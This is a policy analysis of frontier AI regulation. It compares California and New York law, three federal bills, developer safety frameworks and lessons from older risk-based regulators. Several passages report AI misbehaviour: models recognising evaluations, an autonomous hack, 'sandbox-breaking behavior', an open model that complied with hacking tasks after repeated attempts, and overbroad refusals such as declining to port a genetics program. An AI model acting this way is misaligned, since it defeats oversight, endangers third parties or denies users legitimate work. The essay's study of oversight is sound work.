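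The law calls a harm "catastrophic" only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. It therefore regulates events that have not happened, whereas OSHA chose workplaces based on their past injuries.

Developers assess these risks themselves. The state can punish a large developer that fails to publish its framework or breaks it, but does not set the level of safety the framework must reach. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, defend this as a way to learn, arguing that companies hold most of the expertise, that AI changes too quickly for legislators to know which rules will work, and that published evidence will help them write better ones. They also concede that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, so its ability to check developers' assessments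 is limited for now.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its first version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model. It also triggers the heavier duties at $500 million in revenue instead of using the cost of compute, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Revenue is easier to verify, but a start-up that had raised $2 billion and trained the most capable model in the world would fall in the lighter tier if it had no revenue.

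A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and the state's attorney general can also enforce parts of it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The department has long supervised companies from the inside, but one of them, Signature Bank, failed in 2023. Illinois has also passed a law modelled on California's.

### Federal practice and three bills

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, but the government does delay the release of some. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The formal basis is Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review before release. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump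 Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, describes a letter in which five Democratic senators objected that the standards were opaque. If officials do not publish their criteria, outsiders cannot test whether the delayed models are the dangerous ones.

Members of Congress have put forward three main bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

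| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests the models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version of a July bill | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Independent verification organisations | Developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft of 2 December | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |

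The FRONTIER Act has the most elaborate tiers. The July version required every frontier developer to publish a report on each model, and "large" developers also had to report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. "Very large" developers were also subject to licensed verifiers, according to the sponsor's summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The tiers depended on compute, revenue and spending, so they took account of both the model and the company.

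The choice of tester matters more than the tiers, since all three bills would cover the leading developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that government should do the checking at first because there is no independent private verification industry yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that there are only about five leading laboratories, so a government assessor could be faster and more independent. But officials would need enough staff and equipment to keep up with every release. Private verifiers could grow with the industry and pay higher salaries, but they would need a regulator able to tell a careful verifier from a lenient one.

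Rather than wait for Congress, the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. By contrast, most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to take effect, though the power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost at once.

### Developers' own safety frameworks

The frameworks that California requires began as voluntary documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. Legislators have since built on them, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus across state and international rules that developers should have to adopt and publish such documents.

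A safety framework puts models in risk tiers according to what they can do. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur to make a biological weapon, and decides what level of it would call for stronger safeguards. If tests show that a model has reached that level, the company's own rules require it to add protections, such as blocking certain answers and guarding the model's files against theft, before it goes further. A small, cheap model with a dangerous capability would fall into a higher tier, although a compute threshold would miss it.

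Because a company tests its models only at intervals, it has to trigger safeguards at a score below the one it considers dangerous. Suppose experts put the danger at a score of 80 on a test of laboratory knowledge. Better prompting and extra training can add up to 5 points a month, and the company tests every four months. It would have to trigger the safeguards at 60, because a model could gain 20 points before the next test.

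Tests can also be inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that its Claude Opus 4 model had crossed the threshold for stricter protections, but it applied them because its tests could no longer rule this out. Missing information therefore counted against the model, whereas Canada's food agency gave an average score to plants that ignored its questionnaire.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the same company chooses the capabilities, sets the levels, runs the tests and can rewrite the framework. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Making the frameworks legally binding, as California does, stops companies from ignoring what they have published. But it also encourages them to write vague frameworks, because they can be held only to what they promise. Americans for Responsible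 Innovation therefore wants every framework to meet minimum federal standards.

### Other proposals

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argue that the law should regulate AI companies rather than individual models. Training compute has become a worse guide to capability as developers get more out of a model after its main training run, for example by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Many of the dangers also come from a company's conduct, such as how it guards its research secrets or uses unreleased models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest applying the rules to companies that meet a test such as very high yearly spending on AI research, which would exempt academics and small firms. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify*.

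New York's change from compute cost to revenue is a partial move in this direction. The approach works as long as dangerous models are expensive to develop. If a company with twenty staff could build one by copying the abilities of a larger model, a rule for companies that spend heavily would not cover it.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Peter Wills considers another change, in which officials would supervise developers continuously from the inside, as they do banks. The argument for this is that legislators can't write detailed rules for a technology that will have changed before the rules take effect, while a supervisor can ask about whatever the company is currently doing. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators come closest to this. The American bank studies offer some support, since thrifts took more risk when their supervisors left. But discretion also allows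 supervisors to do nothing, as at Silicon Valley Bank, and AI companies can hire away the few people able to do the job.

A third group would rely on liability and insurance. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes that developers pay for the harm their models cause even if they were not careless, and that they be required to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a financial reason to judge the risk accurately. If a developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, a fair premium would be $10 million a year, and halving the risk would save $5 million of that.

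This does not work for the largest harms. No insurer could pay for $1 trillion of damage, and the developer would go bankrupt long before it had paid, so neither would take the full loss into account. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. Insurers would also have few past losses from which to set a price, the same lack of data that regulators face. The SAFE AI Act would combine government testing with liability for developers when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

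### How AI differs from the four sectors

At the time of the Hampton review, Britain had one inspector or enforcement officer for every 137 businesses. With about five leading AI developers, a regulator with 100 qualified assessors could assign 20 to each. It would not need to choose which companies to visit, so it would matter much less whether inspecting the riskiest organisations works better than other ways of choosing. Nor would it have to assume that some developers in this group are safe to leave alone, which was the most dangerous premise in the school and bank cases. It could also run the same test on every developer's models in the same month, which is the best way to find a weakness that several of them share.

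Assessors would still have to ration their testing within the companies, because they could not examine every version of every model for every danger. A dangerous capability that nobody had thought to test for would be a false negative. The premise about low scorers also matters again outside the small group. Smaller developers may reach the same capabilities a year or two later, and once a developer lets the public download a model, no regulator can watch everybody who runs it.

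The shortage of past harm from AI weakens the premise that scores find the riskiest organisations. OSHA could predict injuries because it had years of injury data from thousands of workplaces, and even 13 failing universities were too few to build a reliable score. AI has caused no catastrophe of the size that California's law defines, but it has begun to cause smaller incidents. In July 2026 members of the House responded to an autonomous hack by an OpenAI model with a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Singer and colleagues also mention models that found and exploited unknown software flaws. Incident reports could build a record of such events, but it is unknown whether the companies with the most small incidents are the most likely to cause a disaster.

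Waiting for better outcome data would not help much. If each of five developers had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance of ten years without one would be about 61 per cent. If regulation halved the risk, that chance would rise to about 78 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the rules had worked.

Risk scores go out of date faster for AI developers than for schools. An outstanding school could decline for years before parents noticed, but a developer may release a much more capable model within months of its last assessment, and its staff may already be using the next one, so yearly visits would be too infrequent. The assumption that regulators act on what they learn is also weaker, because they have less time to act. The Food and Drug Administration often took more than a year to return to a plant with serious violations,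 and a frontier developer might have replaced its model several times by then. One provision of the SAFE AI Act addresses this directly by allowing the regulator to limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow.

Some of the feared harms, such as an engineered epidemic, could not be undone. This strengthens the argument for concentrating on the most severe risks, even improbable ones. It also means that regulators can't rely on correcting a bad risk score afterwards. Chicago's inspectors eventually reach the restaurants that their model ranked last and learn where it was wrong, while deposit insurance repays savers after supervisors misjudge a bank. A regulator who wrongly cleared an AI model that then helped to cause an epidemic would learn of the error too late. Regulators would therefore have to act on suspicion, which bank regulators found hard even though they could point to two centuries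 of bank failures.

AI is easier to regulate than banking in one respect. Copies of a model are identical, so an assessor can repeat a developer's test, whereas nobody can rerun a loan to check a bank's estimate of the borrower's chance of default. Repeat testing could make it much safer to assume that firms supply true information than it was with German banks, provided that the regulator gets the same model the company uses and the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test.

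## Which regulatory failures are likely to recur for advanced AI

Regulators in the older sectors failed in six ways that could matter for AI. They trusted scores that did not predict harm, neglected organisations they had rated low risk, relied on firms' own figures, were slow to act on warnings, missed dangers that many firms shared, and lost staff or political support. The evidence that these failures will recur is strong for some and thin for others.

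### Tests that may not predict harm

The indicators Griffiths collected on English universities matched failures no better than chance, and the CQC's risk score placed more than half of the worst hospital trusts outside its highest-risk band. AI developers are better placed because they can test a model on tasks close to the ones they fear. In biology, however, many of the tests are written questions. The leading models outscore experts on some of these, but that doesn't show they would help an amateur in a laboratory.

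*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

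The models seemed to help with parts of the work. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69 per cent of them grew cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial was too small to show more. So few people finished that, by the usual formula, it would have needed roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling.

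Written tests therefore seem to have overstated how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. But developers had released better models by the time the results appeared in February 2026, and the trial did not include trained biologists, who might gain more.

Hacking tests more closely resemble the misuse people fear. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. However, the simulations have no active defenders. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the April 2026 results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps since the institute began testing.

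Whether harm has jumped too depends on the measure. Emberson's *Disclosed CVEs* (2026) counts about 1,300 serious software flaws disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 reported attacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. The share in which AI did some of the attacking with little human direction rose from 16 to 45 per cent. But Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports that polls in June and September detected no rise in the share of American adults affected by cyber incidents since Claude Fable 5 launched in June.

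The number of disclosed flaws measures output rather than harm, and it may rise because defenders are finding and fixing more of them. The database includes only what people noticed and wrote up. The polls come closest to measuring harm, but they cover one summer and leave out attacks on hospitals and companies. It is therefore too early to say whether the jump in test scores predicted anything.

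Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reported more signs than before that the model recognised evaluations. The failure of scores to predict harm is very likely to recur for the worst dangers, such as engineered viruses, because there are no past cases to check the tests against. It is less likely to recur for hacking, where tests resemble real attacks and attacks are frequent enough to be counted.

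### Models outside the rules

Ofsted exempted schools it had rated outstanding from routine inspection for eight years. When routine inspections resumed, about a fifth of the schools it visited first had fallen below good. In AI, open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are the most likely to escape oversight. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary framework provides for reviews of certain closed models, which users can access only through the developer, but so far not of any open ones.

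*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model lags closed ones by finding the first day a closed model matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, uses its own broad index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked only at hacking, as AISI did. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public tests with those on private tests, whose questions developers can't see.

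| Source | What it measured | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Broad index, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Broad index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

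Private tests may be the better guide to general ability, because developers can train models on public questions. The exact figure hardly matters to a regulator, because most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, longer than any of these gaps.

Using a capable model is also getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Across five tests of mathematics, science and games, the cost of a given score fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100,000 today would cost about $7,700 in a year and $600 in two. The decline slows as a capability ages, from 75-fold a year at first to about fivefold two years later, and none of the tests measured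 dangerous capabilities. Still, a regulator who dismisses a danger because only a government could afford to create it may soon be wrong.

AI regulators, unlike Ofsted, need not be taken by surprise, because new capabilities tend to appear first in closed models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that governments can watch the leading developers to see what many more people will soon have. AISI regards the time before open models catch up as a chance for defenders to prepare. Defenders can also use open models. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face, which hosts such models, used one to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. It also quoted a critic who thought this was a poor precedent because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

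This kind of neglect is already happening. Regulators will probably know about the danger, but they can't recall a model once people have copied it, and anyone can remove its safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but it complied after a few more attempts.

### Developers judging their own models

German banks reported default risks for borrowers that were 22 to 29 per cent lower when those estimates determined how much capital the banks needed. AI developers face a similar temptation to understate risk, because a model that crosses one of their own danger thresholds needs more expensive safeguards.

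Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and hacking, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Before the November release, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence from the company's system card. Expert teams had 16 hours to complete a demanding design exercise with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often exaggerated how new its ideas were.

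Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, agreed with the decision but asked what result would have changed it. If a developer does not set that result in advance, it can always decide that a rising score is not yet high enough. Mowshowitz called such judgements "a function of vibes", though mostly good ones, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden leap before it happened. Anthropic also decided that the model had not crossed a threshold on autonomy, and Mowshowitz disagreed. Days earlier METR, a research group that tests AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic about 1.9-fold, and perhaps threefold.

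None of this shows that Anthropic understated the risk. Behn and colleagues could detect bias because several banks rated the same borrower and only some gained from a low estimate. Nobody has made that comparison for AI, but a developer could give its test results to outside assessors without naming the model and see whether they judge the risk the same way.

Safeguards raise the same problem. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85 per cent fewer biology requests, while still barring work such as virology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked a further 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before, which may be true, since the old filter was too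 broad. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes how Fable refused to help rewrite a widely used genetics program in another programming language.

The number of requests a filter blocks isn't enough to tell how many dangerous ones it catches. Suppose a filter blocks 20,000 harmless requests and 95 of the 100 dangerous ones, and is then changed so that it blocks 85 per cent fewer requests. The roughly 3,000 it still blocks could include all 95 dangerous ones or only 40.

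Biased self-assessment is likely to recur, but it should be easier to correct than in banking. METR and AISI both tested Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz could disagree with Anthropic's decisions because the company had published its evidence. Nobody outside a German bank could examine its default models in this way.

### The cost of acting on a warning

The FDA went back within six months in only 9 per cent of cases where it had found a significant violation, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors took no action when the bank failed its own liquidity test. Competition makes it even harder to act on warnings in AI. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds in the first three months, and they suggest that a company can charge extra until its rivals catch up. A developer that held a model back for three months to fix a problem would therefore lose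 much of that income, and by Raschka's measure, a free model might be just as good when it released its own.

Governments face a similar problem across borders. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open models this summer and decided against it. An American ban would not have stopped Moonshot, a Chinese company, from releasing the strongest open model.

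The best evidence that governments can act comes from June 2026. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on Fable and Mythos that barred anyone who was not an American citizen, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using them. Patro explains that the company withdrew both models because it could not check every user's citizenship. The government lifted the controls after a couple of weeks of negotiation.

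That was much faster than anything bank or food regulators managed, and it affected one of the world's most capable models. But the rule depended on who the users were, and it ended in a negotiated settlement. The episode shows that a government will move quickly when it sees a threat to national security. It is weaker evidence that a regulator would act on an ambiguous test result, which is the more common kind of warning. Failures to act are therefore likely to recur, especially where a danger builds gradually.

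### Weaknesses that developers share

Before 2008, many banks depended on the same housing market and the same few insurers. AI developers also depend on shared suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A failure at one of the chip companies would slow every developer but would not make their models dangerous.

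Shared testing methods can make it more likely that every developer misses the same danger. Suppose five developers each test for a dangerous capability, and each test has a 10 per cent chance of missing it. The chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000 if the tests are unrelated, but 1 in 10 if they all use the same test. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, so several developers may rely on the same testers and end up with the same blind spot.

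Regulators in different jurisdictions can make the same mistake. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that nearly every major AI law, in force or in draft, assumed that models improve mainly through larger initial training runs. Developers had already found other ways to improve them, so thresholds based on training compute may miss the same models in both Europe and America.

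Common weaknesses are easier to look for in AI than in banking. AISI already gives the same 70 hacking tasks to models from different companies, whereas American bank supervisors now need specific approval to examine many banks together. Ball adds that developers who exchange safety information directly risk breaking competition law, so an outside body has to collect it. Of the six failures, this one has the thinnest evidence. It seems less likely to recur than the others as long as somebody keeps running the same tests on every leading model, and more likely if all the tests come from one or two organisations.

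### Losing staff and political support

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve planned to cut its bank supervision staff by 30 per cent, less than three years after Silicon Valley Bank failed. AI oversight has already had a bigger reversal. Executive Order 14110, the main American framework for frontier AI, was issued in 2023 and required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs. Caputo notes that President Trump revoked it on the first day of his new term in January 2025. The voluntary reviews his administration set up in 2026 also depend on an executive order, which a later president could revoke just as easily.

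Staffing could be a problem even without political hostility. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, warns that officials may defer too much to companies that know more and pay far better, but thinks agencies can still attract good people by offering public service and real authority. Wills also warns that an agency's remit may grow until the agency neglects the most serious risks.

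Oversight of a few developers should at least be cheap. A regulator employing 100 assessors at $1 million a year each would spend $100 million a year on them. By comparison, Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that 1 per cent more supervisory hours at the Federal Reserve would cost $16 million, which implies a total of about $1.6 billion for all supervisory hours. California and New York could also continue their oversight if the federal government stopped.

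Even so, this failure is likely to recur within a decade. Support for a regulator tends to be weakest after several quiet years, and quiet years would be little evidence that AI had become safe. A regulator created by statute would be harder to abolish than one created by order, but its staff could still be cut, as happened at the Federal Reserve.

### Remedies that transfer

The most useful remedy comes from the Gujarat audit experiment, in which plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. The White House task force instructed frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, which repeats the arrangement that failed in Gujarat before the experiment.

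Ball's proposal has a similar weakness. It includes safeguards against a race to the lowest standard, but developers would still be the customers of the private bodies that certify them. Government would authorise these bodies, joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Competition between certifiers would reveal which methods work.

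A central fund, rather than the developers, could pay the assessors, and a regulator could assign them by lot. Random assignment would work even with five developers, because stopping a company from choosing a lenient assessor doesn't require a large sample. A second team could repeat some of the tests on an identical copy of the model, and the regulator could base part of the first team's pay on accuracy. Payment for accuracy would not work for judgements where nobody knows the right answer, such as whether a biology result crosses a threshold.

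Ratings for AI models should expire, as Ofsted's top grades should have. Ball reported in 2025 that developers were updating models almost weekly, so reassessing them after every update would be impractical. A rating could instead lapse when a model's scores on a short set of tests rise by a fixed amount, or after a few months if they don't. A rating that relies on a danger being too expensive to exploit should also lapse as costs fall, even if the developer has not changed the model.

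Random checks suit AI regulation only where there are many things to check. A regulator of five developers should visit all of them, but it can still take random samples within each one. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip that fails to answer in time may be working on an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about the work. If an undeclared run used 1 per cent of the chips, a check of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one chip from that run.

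Random checks would be just as useful for the products that thousands of firms build on top of models. Nobody routinely inspects the many products that companies have exempted from the EU's high-risk duties, much as nobody routinely inspected the exempt schools. National authorities could inspect a random sample of these products every year.

Escalating scrutiny partly transfers to AI. Wills describes a supervisor who starts with informal guidance, moves on to requiring changes or delaying a release, and in extreme cases revokes a licence. In the American pollution studies, escalation worked because plants dealt with the regulator every quarter and paid much more if they failed to make repairs. AI developers could face escalating scrutiny for late incident reports, broken promises in their safety frameworks, or results that outside assessors can't reproduce.

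Fines may be too small to matter, however. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, and a company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day. Delaying a release would cost it more than the fine. Escalating sanctions also can't help prevent a catastrophe that happens without smaller breaches first.

### Remedies that need many firms

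Risk scores built from past outcomes do not work for frontier AI developers, because there is too little data. Tracking five developers for ten years would provide only 50 yearly records, probably with no catastrophe in any of them.

A lottery like OSHA's would also fail to show whether closer supervision works. If a regulator picked two of the five developers at random for closer supervision, the clearest possible result would be that those two had fewer incidents than any of the others. There are ten ways to choose two developers from five, so chance alone would produce that result one time in ten, which falls short of the usual one-in-twenty standard for statistical significance.

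Experiments can still help if researchers randomly assign people instead of companies, as Hong and colleagues did. Repeating their trial with each new generation of models, and with enough participants, would show whether the danger was growing. Each repeat would have to be faster than the first trial, whose results took six months to appear.

### Tiers, precaution or a halt

Supporters of risk tiers argue that tiering puts scarce experts where new dangers are most likely to appear. Ball points out that only a few firms build the most advanced models, so a government can watch them without a large new bureaucracy. Caputo values rules that place the burden on big companies and spare ordinary users, and Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model. Broad restrictions would also hinder useful work. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster building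 speech models for the Māori language, and an open model that diagnoses cassava disease offline on East African farmers' phones.

The biology trial gives this side some support, because novices actually got less help than written tests had led people to fear. This side also has reason to worry about badly drawn tiers, since Ball warns that a fixed threshold will eventually burden small firms that can't comply.

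Critics doubt that anyone can sort AI by risk. Fry argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties, where nobody can calculate how likely or how bad the harm would be. Suppose a model might cause $1 trillion of damage, and informed people put the yearly chance anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The expected cost is then between $10 million and $10 billion a year, which could justify either a light check or a ban. Fry adds that any ranking of risks reflects judgements about whose interests matter most, and tends to leave out people who already have little say.

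One response is to put the burden of proof on the developer. Belfield suggests first requiring companies to submit a structured argument that a planned training run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. Later, regulators might have to approve each run before it could go ahead. A lack of evidence would then stop a model, whereas most tiered rules let it proceed. If nobody could yet make a convincing safety argument, the approval rule would in effect halt the training runs it covered.

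A precautionary approach still needs categories. Belfield's approvals would apply only to training runs above a compute threshold, so they would miss the same risks as any other rule that uses one. The two sides disagree mainly about what should happen above the threshold while the evidence is missing. Wills would have officials watch developers closely but hold back from strict rules, because many of the gravest risks are still speculative. That is reasonable if a warning comes in time and the regulator can still reverse the decision.

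Releasing a closed model is at least partly reversible, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew Fable within days. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so the case for requiring approval before release is much stronger for those models. But an American approval requirement could have held back Amazon's Ergo without affecting Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was already about three months ahead of it.
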